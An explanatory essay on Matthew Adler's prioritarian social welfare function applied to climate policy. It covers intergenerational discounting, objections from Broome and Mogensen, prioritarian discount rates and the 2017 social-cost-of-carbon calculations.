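# Matthew D. Adler's prioritarian approach to climate change and intergenerational discounting

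## How Adler's prioritarian formula weighs people's well-being

Matthew D. Adler is a law professor at Duke University who also holds posts in economics, philosophy and public policy. According to Duke Law's profile page, *Matthew Adler*, his current research centres on prioritarianism, the view that a given change in well-being matters more the worse off the person it affects. He applies it to several fields, including climate change, where it is hard to decide how much the present generation should give up for later ones. People alive now bear the cost of cutting emissions, but most of the benefit goes to people born later, who will probably be richer on average, though some of them will live in poor countries.

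Adler develops his prioritarian approach in three main papers. In *Future Generations* (2009), he argues for giving later generations the same weight as the present one. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (2015), he and Nicolas Treich discuss the ethical choices an analyst must make before applying the approach to climate policy. In *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon* (2017), Adler, Anthoff and colleagues put numbers into the formula to calculate what one more ton of CO2 costs in present dollars.

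### Two ways of adding up well-being

All three papers use a social welfare function (SWF), a formula that ranks outcomes by the well-being of everyone in them. The analyst first describes each person's income, health and other circumstances in each outcome that a policy might have. A well-being function, u, turns each person's situation into a number. In these papers, the SWF combines the numbers into a single score for each outcome and ranks the outcomes by score. The method assumes that well-being is comparable across people, which many economists deny, and that only well-being affects how good an outcome is.

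The utilitarian SWF is a plain sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N

The prioritarian SWF passes each number through a function g before adding:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(u_N)

Here g is strictly increasing, so more well-being for anyone raises the score. It is also strictly concave, meaning that its graph rises less and less steeply, so the same gain raises the score more when it goes to someone worse off.

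The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture set off most of the philosophical debate, illustrated the difference between utilitarianism and prioritarianism with a case from Thomas Nagel. Adler and Norheim retell it in *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022). A parent has one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. The sick child could get treatment in the city, while the healthy child would flourish in the suburb. Parfit set the well-being of the healthy and sick children at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 in the city. A prioritarian may choose the city, because one unit for the sick child can outweigh five for the healthy one if g curves sharply enough.

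Parfit distinguished prioritarianism from a belief in equality. People at high altitude find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian cares about the sick child's low level of well-being, whatever the sibling's level.

### What separates the two views

Five axioms, given some technical assumptions about measurement, pick out the prioritarian family:

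- Pareto: if some people are better off in one outcome and nobody is worse off, that outcome is better.
- Anonymity: swapping well-being levels between people leaves an outcome equally good.
- Pigou-Dalton: moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with nothing lost on the way and without reversing their positions, makes the outcome better.
- Separability: people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking, whatever their level.
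- Continuity: very small changes in well-being do not produce sudden jumps in the ranking.

The utilitarian sum satisfies all of them except Pigou-Dalton. Take two people at 20 and 10, and move 2 units from the first to the second. The new levels are 18 and 12, so the total is still 30 and a utilitarian sees no improvement. If g is the square root, the prioritarian score rises from 7.63 to 7.71. Some egalitarians reject separability because they think how people compare with one another matters in itself. But as Adler and Treich point out, a utilitarian cannot use a challenge to separability or continuity against a prioritarian, because utilitarians accept both axioms too.

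The dispute therefore depends on whether Pigou-Dalton is true. Adler supports it with an argument from claims, which builds on Nagel's work. For any two outcomes, a person who would be better off in one has a claim in its favour, and a person equally well off in both has no claim. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off the person is, measured by the average of their well-being levels in the two outcomes. In the transfer above, the first person would lose 2 units and the second would gain 2. The second is worse off with or without the transfer, so that person's claim is stronger and the transfer is an improvement. Adler adds that this holds "at least" if the worse-off person is not responsible for being worse off, though the basic formula has no term for responsibility.

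Adler's formula weighs each person's well-being over a whole life. He holds that claims belong to persons rather than to years or moments, and a human being normally remains the same person from birth to death. A student who lives on very little for three years and prospers for the next fifty therefore has a weaker claim than someone who is poor throughout life. The climate calculations by Adler and colleagues are coarser, because they use the average consumption of each region in each period and don't track any individual's lifetime well-being.

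A utilitarian could accept most of the claims argument, including that people have claims, that bigger stakes make claims stronger, and even that lifetimes are the right unit. But a utilitarian will deny that a claim weakens as its holder's level of well-being rises. Adler defends that premise by appealing to fairness, and it is hard to see what more basic ground there could be. The argument seems better at explaining why a prioritarian would accept Pigou-Dalton than at persuading someone who does not already find it plausible.

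### Dasgupta's and Broome's objections

In a 2008 article on climate change, the economist Partha Dasgupta called prioritarianism "ad hoc" and could not see why it deserved a name. He preferred a utilitarianism that is averse to inequality in consumption, and so already counts an extra dollar as worth less when it goes to a rich person. Adler and Treich answer that prioritarianism is "hardly 'ad hoc'", since it rests on the Pigou-Dalton principle, and they point to a long defence in Adler's 2012 book.

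This reply succeeds against the charge as Dasgupta put it, because a view that axioms fully describe is not ad hoc, although that does not make it correct. Dasgupta's alternative is also incomplete. The sick child in Nagel's case is not short of money, so no assumption about the declining value of a dollar gives that child's well-being extra weight.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, is a more serious opponent. In Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* (2008), Broome reported having "concluded that prioritarianism is mistaken" and, for lack of space, referred readers to two earlier books for the arguments. Adler and Norheim list Broome among the philosophers who prefer utilitarianism. They say an important argument from this group is that when policies have uncertain results, a prioritarian must give up at least one attractive principle that a utilitarian can keep. Prioritarians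 can reply, they say, that keeping Pigou-Dalton justifies the loss. Reasonable people will disagree about which of the two intuitions to give up.

### From money to well-being, and why the formula needs a zero

To apply the formula to climate change, an analyst has to choose u and g. Adler and colleagues follow the usual practice in climate economics and let well-being depend on consumption, c, which is roughly what a person spends:

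u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or log c when η = 1

The marginal-utility parameter, η, sets how quickly the well-being gained from an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At η = 0, an extra dollar adds the same amount of well-being for everyone. At η = 1, it adds ten times as much for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $10,000, and at η = 2, a hundred times as much. The 2017 calculations use values from 0 to 3, with 1 as the central value.

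For g, Adler favours the form named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

W = Σ u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or Σ log u when γ = 1

The priority parameter, γ, sets how much extra weight the SWF gives to the well-being of worse-off people. A small gain to someone at level u has the weight u^(−γ). At γ = 0 the formula is utilitarian. As γ grows without limit, the formula approaches leximin, which compares outcomes by their worst-off person and looks at the next worst-off only to break a tie. With Parfit's numbers, the suburb still has the higher score at γ = 1, but the city does at γ = 2.

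Many other functions are concave. The argument for Atkinson's is that only this family gives the same ranking when one multiplies everyone's well-being by the same positive number. The unit of well-being is arbitrary, so the ranking should not depend on it.

The zero point is arbitrary too, and here the formula needs help. A well-being scale that economists build from people's preferences is like a temperature scale, with neither a natural unit nor a natural zero. Suppose one adds 10 to every number in Parfit's case. For a utilitarian both totals rise by 20 and nothing changes. For a prioritarian with γ = 2 the verdict flips: with the children at 30 and 20 in the city and at 35 and 19 in the suburb, the suburb now comes out ahead. Before using the formula, a prioritarian must therefore say where zero lies. Adler and colleagues do this by choosing a consumption level, c-zero, and measuring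 well-being from there:

u\*(c) = u(c) − u(c-zero)

This u\* then replaces u in Atkinson's formula. In their central case, they set c-zero at $500 a year, based on the World Bank's extreme poverty lines of $1.25 and later $1.90 a day. With η = 1, a person on $1,000 has a well-being of 0.69 and a person on $2,000 has 1.39, exactly twice as much.

A person at the zero level has absolute priority because, for any positive γ, the weight u\*^(−γ) grows without limit as u\* approaches zero. With γ = 1 and c-zero at $500, a small gain in well-being counts about 139 times as much for a person on $505 as for a person on $2,000, and about 690 times as much for a person on $501.

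The formula doesn't work when well-being is below zero. At γ = 1 it takes the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value. At γ = 2 it gives a person at −1 a score of +1 and a person at 10 a score of −0.1, so the worse-off person scores higher. Adler and Treich conclude that c-zero should lie at or below subsistence, the lowest consumption at which a person can stay alive, though they acknowledge that this is debatable.

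However, lowering the zero reduces the effect of γ. If c-zero were $1, the person on $2,000 would be only 1.1 times as well off as the person on $1,000, so γ would make little difference to how they are weighted. Adler and colleagues note that, in general, when η is 1 or more, γ matters less and less as c-zero approaches $0. Their $500 zero works because all the regional averages they use lie above it. An individual on $1.25 a day lives on about $456 a year and would fall outside the formula. An analyst with data on individuals would have to lower the zero and either accept weaker priority at a given γ or raise γ to compensate. This is probably the most awkward part of the formula, and utilitarianism has no equivalent problem as long as the population is fixed.

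### Choosing γ

Adler and colleagues propose a thought experiment to help people choose a value for γ. A policy takes a small amount of well-being from a better-off person and gives it to a worse-off one, but some of it is lost in the transfer. People then judge how large the loss can be while the policy still makes things better.

If one person is K times as well off as another, a unit of well-being counts K^γ times as much for the worse-off person. Transferring well-being from the better-off person to the worse-off one is therefore an improvement as long as the share lost is less than 1 − 1/K^γ.

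| γ | Largest loss if one person is twice as well off | Largest loss if one person is three times as well off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 88% | 96% |

A utilitarian accepts no loss of well-being when it is transferred from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Someone who would reject a transfer that loses three-quarters of the well-being, when the recipient is half as well off as the giver, should choose a γ below 2. The person answering has to be impartial, since anyone who feels closer to either party will give a different answer.

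The test is rather abstract because nobody can hand over units of well-being, so Adler and colleagues also give a version in dollars. In a transfer from a person on $2,000 to a person on $1,000, with η = 1 and c-zero at $500, a utilitarian would accept losing up to 50 cents of each dollar, because a dollar does the poorer person twice as much good. A prioritarian with γ = 1 would accept losing up to 75 cents, of which 50 come from η and 25 from γ.

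The parameter η describes how money affects a person's well-being. Economists usually estimate it from the financial risks people will take, and the estimates often fall between 0.5 and 3. The parameter γ reflects an ethical judgment about how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Surveys can measure what people think γ should be, but economists can't infer it from the risks people take with their own money.

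Estimating η from gambles assumes that people are neutral about risks to their well-being, however cautious they are about money. Adler and colleagues state this assumption openly. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls it Bernoulli's Hypothesis and finds it implausible on its face, though he allows that a theoretical defence exists. It implies that one unit of well-being for certain is no better for a person than an even chance of two units or none. If people are also cautious about risks to their well-being, their choices between gambles overstate how quickly extra money loses its effect on well-being, and the estimate of η is too high. The analyst would then give the poor extra weight that reflects neither what a dollar does for them nor a considered judgment about priority. Broome considers how to measure well-being a central issue in deciding whether prioritarianism is credible.

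## Why Adler gives later generations equal weight, and what discount rate follows

Economists who assess climate policy usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. They may discount money, giving a dollar of later consumption less weight than a dollar now, often because the recipient will be richer and benefit less from it. They may also discount well-being, giving an equal improvement in someone's life less weight merely because it comes later. The yearly rate at which they discount well-being is called pure time preference, ρ.

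The usual equation in climate economics goes back to a 1928 article by Frank Ramsey and adds the two together:

social discount rate ≈ ρ + η × growth in consumption

The social discount rate is the lowest yearly return at which giving up consumption now for consumption later raises social welfare. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how fast the world should cut emissions. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019) traces their dispute mainly to discounting. Nordhaus sets ρ, the yearly rate for discounting future well-being, at 1.5%, and Stern sets it at 0.1%. Well-being a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as well-being today at Nordhaus's rate, and about nine-tenths as much at Stern's.

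Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than an equally good one next year is discounting within a single life. Adler leaves open whether that makes sense, since it depends on what fully informed, rational and self-interested people would prefer. He objects to discounting between people, where the formula first works out each person's lifetime well-being and then shrinks it according to date of birth:

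W = Σ D(bᵢ) × g(uᵢ)

Here bᵢ is person i's year of birth, and D gets smaller as that year gets later.

Discounting within a life can bring back discounting between people. Adler's own example of within-life discounting attaches the weights to calendar years, which, taken literally, gives a life begun in 2100 a lower number than an identical life begun in 2000. To avoid this, the weights would have to depend on the time since each person's birth. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* that the rates within and between generations must match to avoid very counterintuitive results, though both could plausibly be zero.

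Generations also overlap, as the economist John Quiggin stressed in *“Future generations” are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012). If a government discounts well-being by calendar year at 3%, a year of good health at age 60 counts less than a quarter as much for a newborn as for someone who is 50 now. Pure time preference therefore disadvantages young people already alive as well as the unborn.

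### The argument from impartiality

Adler's 2009 argument applies to what he calls the core case, in which the same finite set of people exists whatever policy the government chooses. He treats the social welfare function (SWF) as a tool for moral deliberation, which has to be impartial, and he finds it very hard to see how being born later could matter morally.

Suppose that in one outcome a person born earlier has lifetime well-being of 50 and a person born later has 100, and that a second outcome swaps these levels. Anonymity makes the outcomes equally good, but a formula that discounts by birth date ranks the second higher because it gives the earlier person more weight. If the weight D is 1 for the earlier person and 0.5 for the later one, and the function g applied to well-being is the square root, the first outcome scores 12.1 and the second 13.5.

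Someone who favours earlier generations could deny that the swap leaves things equally good. Adler therefore adds a case, borrowed from Cowen, that relies on a weaker principle, Pareto indifference, on which two outcomes are equally good if everyone is exactly as well off in one as in the other. In this case, Jim's parents can either have him in the ordinary way or freeze the fertilised egg and have him 60 years later, and everyone's lifetime well-being, including Jim's, is the same either way. At 1.5% a year, the formula gives Jim's life only 41% as much weight if his parents wait. It therefore ranks one outcome above the other even though nobody gains or loses, which is much harder to defend than preferring one of the outcomes in the swap.

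The claims argument for prioritarianism also supports giving later generations equal weight. Adler asks what could justify treating a person's claim as weaker just because that person is born later.

### Replies to the usual defences of discounting

Most defences of a positive rate of pure time preference, ρ, start from economic growth. If later generations are richer, an extra dollar will do them less good. Adler agrees, but the well-being function u already reflects this, so adding ρ for the same reason would count it twice. Parfit (1981) had similarly argued in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* that the reason to give these benefits less weight is that the recipients are better off, which may not be true of some of our successors.

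The opportunity-cost defence of discounting is that the money could be invested instead. Suppose a policy costs $100 now and gives the next generation $200 in 20 years, while the market pays 5% a year. Investing the $100 would give them about $265. An undiscounted SWF might still rank the policy first if the only alternative were to do nothing. Adler's solution is to include investment among the options, where the SWF will rank it above the policy without discounting well-being.

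Investment returns justify discounting only if someone will actually make the investment and pass on the proceeds. Parfit imagines a policy that may cause genetic deformities. A government that plans to compensate the victims can set aside less money today for a deformity in 20 years than for one next year. If it will never pay, the later deformity matters just as much as the earlier one. Some benefits can't be reinvested, such as people's enjoyment of countryside that a new airport would destroy.

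Adler accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities that a decision-maker assigns to outcomes, without changing how the outcomes are ranked. Parfit argues that predictions don't become less reliable by a constant percentage each year, and that some are more likely to be true of the distant future than of the near future.

Stern's 0.1% stands for the yearly risk of human extinction, which comes to about one chance in ten over a century. Adler and Treich object that using a fixed rate assumes that no one can affect this risk, although climate change may itself raise it. They would rather include extinction among each policy's possible outcomes, which also raises the question of how to value populations of different sizes.

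The last defence appeals to what governments and markets do. Nordhaus works backwards from the return on capital. If capital earns 5.5%, for example, and growth is 2% with η = 2, the Ramsey equation leaves 1.5% for ρ. Adler and Treich reply, following Hume, that one can't get an "ought" from an "is", so even if the present generation favours itself, that doesn't show that it should.

The reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up a good deal of economic theory. JW Mason, commenting at Crooked Timber, observed that market interest rates behave as if they contained pure time preference. Anyone who rejects pure time preference must therefore stop treating those rates as a guide to how society should divide resources over time. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, thinks philosophers have been right to reject most, but not all, of the reasons economists give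 for tying discount rates to market interest rates.

### Ethics, self-interest and partiality

Adler and Treich don't expect governments to follow the social welfare function (SWF) exactly. Someone who lived by it every day "would be a kind of saint", and a government that gave foreigners and the unborn the same weight as its own citizens would be extraordinary. They draw on the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought a person could rationally pursue moral aims, self-interest, or a mixture of the two. In the extreme version of this view, a generation could rationally ignore later people altogether. A government may rationally treat the ethical ranking given by the SWF as one input among several.

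This makes the theory easier to accept but less useful as advice. A finance ministry that discounts well-being at 1.5% could describe its choice as a reasonable mixture of ethics and self-interest, and the formula sets no limit by which to judge that rate too high. Adler and Treich call the balance between ethics and self-interest a vital topic but set it aside.

Their division also has no obvious place for parents who put their own children first. Such parents aren't selfish, and most people think they are doing nothing wrong. Mogensen uses this to defend pure time preference. A man who cares more about his wife than about strangers need not think that strangers have a lower moral status. In the same way, people may care most about their children, somewhat less about their grandchildren, and still less about each later generation. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

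The argument that kinship justifies discounting has a gap where climate change is concerned. Many people in rich countries are no more closely related to the poor of today's developing countries than to the poor of the next century, so kinship gives them no reason to put either group first. Mogensen responds by asking what humanity as a whole should do. Suppose two parents can rescue two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Together they have most reason to save the two children, even though neither parent has a special reason to save the other's child. Likewise, people alive now may together have more reason to care about the next generation, who are their children, than about later ones. Mogensen admits that this leaves questions open, including how a group can have a parent's reasons when it is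 nobody's parent.

The frozen embryo case does not count against kinship discounting, because Jim is his parents' child whenever he is born. But kinship discounting does violate anonymity. Adler and Treich say that impartiality is anonymity for anyone who judges acts by their effects on well-being, and that other moral theories understand impartiality differently. So the disagreement is about whether morality itself allows partiality, and the two sides may be closer than they look. Mogensen holds that people may, but need not, put themselves before their descendants, although he thinks some partiality among descendants is obligatory. One could accept Adler's ranking of outcomes and still believe that the present generation is permitted to choose an outcome other than the best one.

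Kinship also limits how far discounting can go. The concern people owe their descendants as kin comes on top of the concern they owe everyone, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. At 1.5% a year, the weight on well-being falls to 1/1,710 after 500 years. Mogensen thinks that putting one of us ahead of 1,710 living strangers would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty", and suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500. A constant 1.5% rate takes about 417 years to reach that floor, so this limit by itself does not rule out Nordhaus's rate over the next century or two. In the journal version of the paper, *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Mogensen still holds that the limitations of kinship discounting largely disappear for global decisions.

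Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, criticises philosophers for ascribing to economists a commitment they need not accept. As Mogensen explains, economists kept the mathematics of Ramsey's utilitarian theory but not necessarily its impartial morality, so their formula might instead express what a society may choose, given its particular attachments. This criticism doesn't apply to Adler, who says openly that the SWF is a tool for impartial ethics, but it does mean that his argument can't show that every economist who uses a positive ρ is mistaken. Kelleher concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, but closes with a further argument that, if sound, would be decisive against its present use in much of welfare economics.

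### Would the present have to starve itself?

None of this answers the objection that has worried economists most, which is that the present generation may have to give up almost everything if well-being counts equally whenever it occurs and savings earn a positive return. As Mogensen reports, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference a generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, and called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain". Mogensen concedes that appealing to kinship doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough future population will outweigh the present even if each future person gets a weight of only 1/500.

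Adler tests the objection with a simple model of two equal-sized generations, each living for one period. The first holds a stock of resources, S, consumes c₁, and saves the rest at a return r, so the second consumes (S − c₁)(1 + r). Well-being is proportional to consumption (η = 0), which makes the problem as severe as possible. Utilitarianism implies that the first generation should save everything, because each unit saved produces more than one unit later.

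A prioritarian stops saving when one more unit would raise the score equally whether consumed now or saved. A unit consumed now adds c₁^(−γ), and a unit saved adds (1 + r) × c₂^(−γ). Setting these equal gives

c₁ = S / [1 + (1 + r)^((1−γ)/γ)]

With 100 units that double if saved, the results are:

| γ | First generation consumes | Second generation consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 200 |
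| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 82.8 |
| Growing without limit | 66.7 | 66.7 |

For any γ above zero, the first generation keeps something, because saving more makes it worse off and strengthens its claim to the next unit. Adler concludes that cases like this should help people decide how much priority to give the worse off. Someone who finds the sacrifice at a given γ too great should choose a higher γ and need not give up impartiality.

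A utilitarian can also escape the extreme result by letting the value of extra consumption decline. With logarithmic well-being (η = 1), the utilitarian split is 50 and 100, the same as the prioritarian split at γ = 1 above. The two kinds of protection can work together. Adler and Treich solve a similar model with η below 1 and c-zero at $0, and find that

c₂ / c₁ = (1 + r)^(1/[η + γ(1−η)])

With the same 100 units and η = 0.5, a utilitarian leaves the first generation 33.3 units, while a prioritarian with γ = 1 leaves it 50.

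The problem is harder with more than two generations. Suppose the 100 units must last for ten generations, and whatever each generation saves doubles before the next. If well-being is proportional to consumption, the first generation keeps only 10 units at γ = 1, while the tenth consumes 5,120. At γ = 2 the first keeps about 30, and even with unlimited priority for the worst off it keeps only about 50. Returns would probably fall long before the tenth generation, which would reduce the sacrifice. But anyone who raises γ to protect the present must apply the same γ among people alive today, and so accept very wasteful transfers from the better off to the worse off. Adler's reply shows that equal weight needn't leave the present generation with nothing, but not that the remaining sacrifice will seem reasonable.

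Parfit suggests a more direct solution, that morality never requires a generation to give up more than a certain amount. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit. If we could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later, with the same sacrifice, we should prevent the large one, but discounting could lead us to prevent the small one.

### The prioritarian discount rate

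Adler gives later people's well-being equal weight, but their dollars can still have a different weight. To find the prioritarian discount rate, Adler and Treich consider a safe project that costs a small amount now and pays off t years later. The project is worthwhile if its payoff times the weight on a dollar in year t exceeds its cost times the weight on a dollar now.

With η = 1, an extra dollar adds 1/c to the well-being of a person who consumes c. The prioritarian formula multiplies this by [ln(c/c-zero)]^(−γ), so the weight on the dollar is

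(1/c) × [ln(c/c-zero)]^(−γ)

Let c₁ be consumption now, m its yearly growth and d the discount rate. The project breaks even when

(1 + d)^t = (1 + m)^t × [1 + t × ln(1 + m) / ln(c₁/c-zero)]^γ

The first factor on the right is the utilitarian part. The second is extra, and comes from the later person's being better off. For small growth rates and short periods, the equation simplifies to a prioritarian version of the Ramsey rule:

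d ≈ m × [1 + γ / ln(c₁/c-zero)]

If growth is 2%, present consumption is $10,000, c-zero is $500 and γ = 1, priority for the worse off raises the discount rate by a third, from the utilitarian 2% to 2.67%, because the natural logarithm of 20 (10,000/500) is about 3. A prioritarian therefore discounts money at a higher rate than a utilitarian, even if neither discounts well-being.

Under the exact formula, the prioritarian discount rate falls as the payoff gets further away, from 2.67% over one year to 2.52% over a hundred. Adler and Treich describe the rate as independent of how far away the payoff is, which is true only of the approximation. With steady growth, logarithmic well-being rises by the same amount every year. That amount is a shrinking proportion of people's existing well-being, so the extra discount for being better off builds up more slowly over time. The gap between the one-year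 and hundred-year rates is wider near the zero level of well-being. For someone on $1,000 a year, the exact rate is 4.9% over one year and 3.4% over a hundred.

These differences matter over long periods. A utilitarian who doesn't discount future well-being would give up to about $138,000 now for a benefit of $1 million in a hundred years, while a prioritarian would give up to about $83,000. Adding Nordhaus's 1.5% to the utilitarian's discount rate would cut the utilitarian's figure to about $31,000.

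For other values of η, Adler and Treich derive

d ≈ m × [η + γ(1−η) / (1 − (c₁/c-zero)^(η−1))]

With the other numbers unchanged, priority raises the rate from zero to 2.1% when η = 0, but only from 4% to 4.1% when η = 2. At high values of η, the declining value of money already accounts for nearly all the discounting.

The prioritarian addition to the discount rate is positive only if later people are better off. It is zero without growth and negative if consumption falls. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the utilitarian rate is −1% and the prioritarian rate is about −1.33%, so the prioritarian puts more weight on the future than the utilitarian does. Over 50 years of such decline, a utilitarian would give up as much as $1.65 today to provide a later person with $1, and a prioritarian would give up nearly $2. Pure time preference would reduce the weight on later people even as they became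 poorer. The formula stops working if consumption falls to c-zero, which would take about 300 years at this rate.

All these rates assume that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount. But the person who pays to cut emissions may live on $40,000 a year, and the person who benefits a century later on $2,000. With η = 1, a dollar then counts 20 times as much for the later person on the utilitarian formula, and about 63 times as much on the prioritarian formula with γ = 1 and c-zero at $500, even if the world has grown richer.

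## The social cost of carbon with priority for the worse off

To decide whether a cut in emissions is worth its cost, a government has to put the harm from a ton of CO2 into dollars. The usual measure is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the loss of present consumption that is as bad for social welfare as emitting one more ton. If the SCC is $100, a policy that cuts emissions for $60 a ton is an improvement on doing nothing, and one that costs $150 a ton is not. The SCC is a ratio:

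SCC = welfare lost through one ton's damage / welfare value of one present dollar

To calculate the numerator, an analyst uses a model to estimate how much an extra ton of emissions reduces consumption in each region and period. Ill health and other harms count as the loss of consumption that would be equally bad. The analyst multiplies each loss by the weight on a dollar for the people who suffer it and adds the results. The denominator is the weight on a dollar today, which depends on who gives it up. The analyst must therefore choose a normalization region, whose present consumption is the unit.

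Suppose that a ton emitted now does only one piece of damage, costing someone who lives on $10,000 a year $10 a century from now. With the marginal-utility parameter η at 1, the priority parameter γ at 1 and the zero level at $500, the SCC is:

| Who gives up the present dollar | Utilitarian, no time preference | Utilitarian, ρ = 1% | Prioritarian, no time preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on $40,000 | $40.00 | $14.79 | $58.51 |
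| Someone on $2,000 | $2.00 | $0.74 | $0.93 |

The damage is the same in both rows. The figures in the first row are higher because a dollar does little for someone on $40,000, so it takes more of that person's dollars to match the later loss.

### The 2017 calculation

Adler and colleagues made the full calculation with RICE, Nordhaus's regional model of the climate and the world economy. They assumed business as usual, so emissions and growth follow their expected course rather than the one that would maximise social welfare. On this path they compared two social welfare functions (SWFs). The first was the discounted utilitarian formula that dominates climate economics, with pure time preference, ρ, at 1% a year. (In a survey of 197 experts on discounting, the mean was 1.1% and the median 0.5%.) The second was the prioritarian formula without time preference, with γ = 1 and c-zero at $500.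 They varied η from 0 to 3 for both.

Adler and his coauthors expressed the results in four ways. Two use a single normalization region, either the US or Africa, which is the poorest region in RICE. The third, "World-Fair", assumes that all regions share the cost in proportion to their consumption. The fourth, "Global", assigns everyone alive at the same time the world's average consumption, as many other SCC studies do.

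In 2015 dollars and with US normalization, the discounted utilitarian SCC is between $300 and $2,000 a ton, depending on η, and the prioritarian SCC is between $2,000 and $5,100. Both are much lower with African or World-Fair normalization. The prioritarian SCC is higher than the utilitarian one in all four calculations once η reaches 0.5, but with African normalization it is lower when η is small.

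The gap narrows as η rises. At η = 2, with the zero level set at $500, someone on $72,400 is only about 5% better off than someone on $10,000, so priority for the worse off makes little distinction between them. Growth alone also reduces the weight on distant losses so much that most of the SCC probably comes from the next few decades, when a 1% time preference has had less time to compound.

Adler and colleagues also looked at whether the SCC becomes extreme, which they define as above $10,000 a ton. Without time preference, the utilitarian SCC passes that threshold when η is close to zero. A γ of 0.3 keeps the SCC below it in all four calculations, even at η = 0. As in Adler's two-generation model, a little priority for the worse off protects the present generation without any time preference. But $10,000 is a high threshold, and many people would find $5,000 a ton excessive too.

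### How to use a figure in the thousands

In a 2016 draft of the study, Adler and colleagues say the US-normalized SCC is meant for a decision-maker who is impartial between countries and generations and is considering a policy that only present US citizens will pay for. If several regions pay, the decision-maker needs a blended SCC, which averages the welfare value of a present dollar across those regions, weighted by each region's share of the cost.

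World-Fair is one such blend, but a prioritarian might not consider it fair. Take two regions with equal populations, one consuming $40,000 per person and the other $2,000. If they pay in proportion to consumption, the poorer region pays less than 5% of the bill. At η = 1, it still bears half of the utilitarian welfare loss and, with γ = 1, about three-quarters of the prioritarian loss. A prioritarian would have reason to ask the richer region to pay more than its proportional share, which would move the blended SCC closer to the US figure.

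The SCC compares cutting emissions with doing nothing, but a rich country has other options, such as giving money to poorer people. In the one-loss example above, an American on $40,000 could prevent a ton of emissions for $20, and a prioritarian values that ton at $58.51 of the American's money. However, a dollar counts about 63 times as much for someone on $2,000, so giving that person the $20 would be worth more than $1,200 on the same scale.

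Adler and colleagues derive the general rule that cutting emissions is better than a cash transfer to a poorer region only if cutting a ton costs less than the SCC normalized to that region. In the example, that limit is 93 cents, and it would rise to $1.85 if half the money were lost in the transfer.

The US figure is therefore the most a rich country should pay per ton if it would otherwise keep the money. If it would otherwise send the money to Africa, the African figure is a better guide. As with the argument about investing for later generations, the alternative matters only if someone will carry it out. Adler and colleagues doubt that governments would make transfers as large as either SWF might recommend, even if the recommendation allowed for corruption, administrative costs and weaker incentives to earn in the rich countries. They also think it naive to expect US policymakers to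 spend thousands of dollars to prevent a ton of emissions.

Some climate economists build this political limit into the formula with Negishi weights, which scale each region's well-being so that an extra dollar has the same welfare value everywhere. International transfers then never increase total welfare in the formula. At η = 1, the weights give 20 times as much weight to the well-being of a person on $40,000 as to that of a person on $2,000. Adler and colleagues reject Negishi weights for not treating regions impartially. They prefer to calculate what the ethical ideal implies and let policymakers decide how closely to follow it.

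An advantage of their approach is that it keeps the ethical and political judgments apart. With Negishi weights, a reader can't tell whether a low SCC reflects small damage or the poverty of the people who suffer it. It is also inconsistent to discount benefits to a richer future because extra money is worth less to richer people, but ignore the same effect between regions. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, find this inconsistency in the wider SCC literature, where economists justify discounting this way but often leave out inequality between countries.

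### Why priority can raise or lower the SCC

Moving from discounted utilitarianism to undiscounted prioritarianism removes time preference, which raises the social cost of carbon. It also adds priority for the worse off, which lowers the social cost of carbon if the people who suffer the damage are better off than the people who pay to prevent it. In that case, the net effect depends on which of the two effects is larger.

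Let η = 1 and suppose that the victims' region has average consumption of $10,000 today and grows by 2% a year, reaching about $72,400 in a century. Both formulas already give a later dollar less weight because its owner is richer. The table shows the further factor by which time preference or priority multiplies the weight on a loss, with γ = 1 and c-zero at $500:

| Years until the loss | Time preference of 1% | Priority, payer on $10,000 | Priority, payer on $1,000 |
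|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

For a loss a century away, the prioritarian social cost of carbon is higher than the discounted utilitarian one if the payer has $10,000, but lower if the payer has $1,000. Time preference reduces the weight of a future loss by the same percentage every year, whereas priority for the worse off reduces it more and more slowly as people get richer. Prioritarianism therefore gives a loss 300 years away more weight than discounted utilitarianism does, even when the payer is poor.

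This probably helps explain why the prioritarian SCC was higher even with African normalization, except at low η. The example also exaggerates the contrast between Africa and the future. No region in RICE averages less than $2,191 a person, and some of the later victims live in Africa, where people start from a lower level.

The comparison also depends on the 1% rate of time preference. At 0.5%, the median in the expert survey, a century of time preference multiplies the weight on a loss by 0.61, almost exactly the same factor as priority for the worse off gives when the payer has $10,000. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that other central values would change the comparison.

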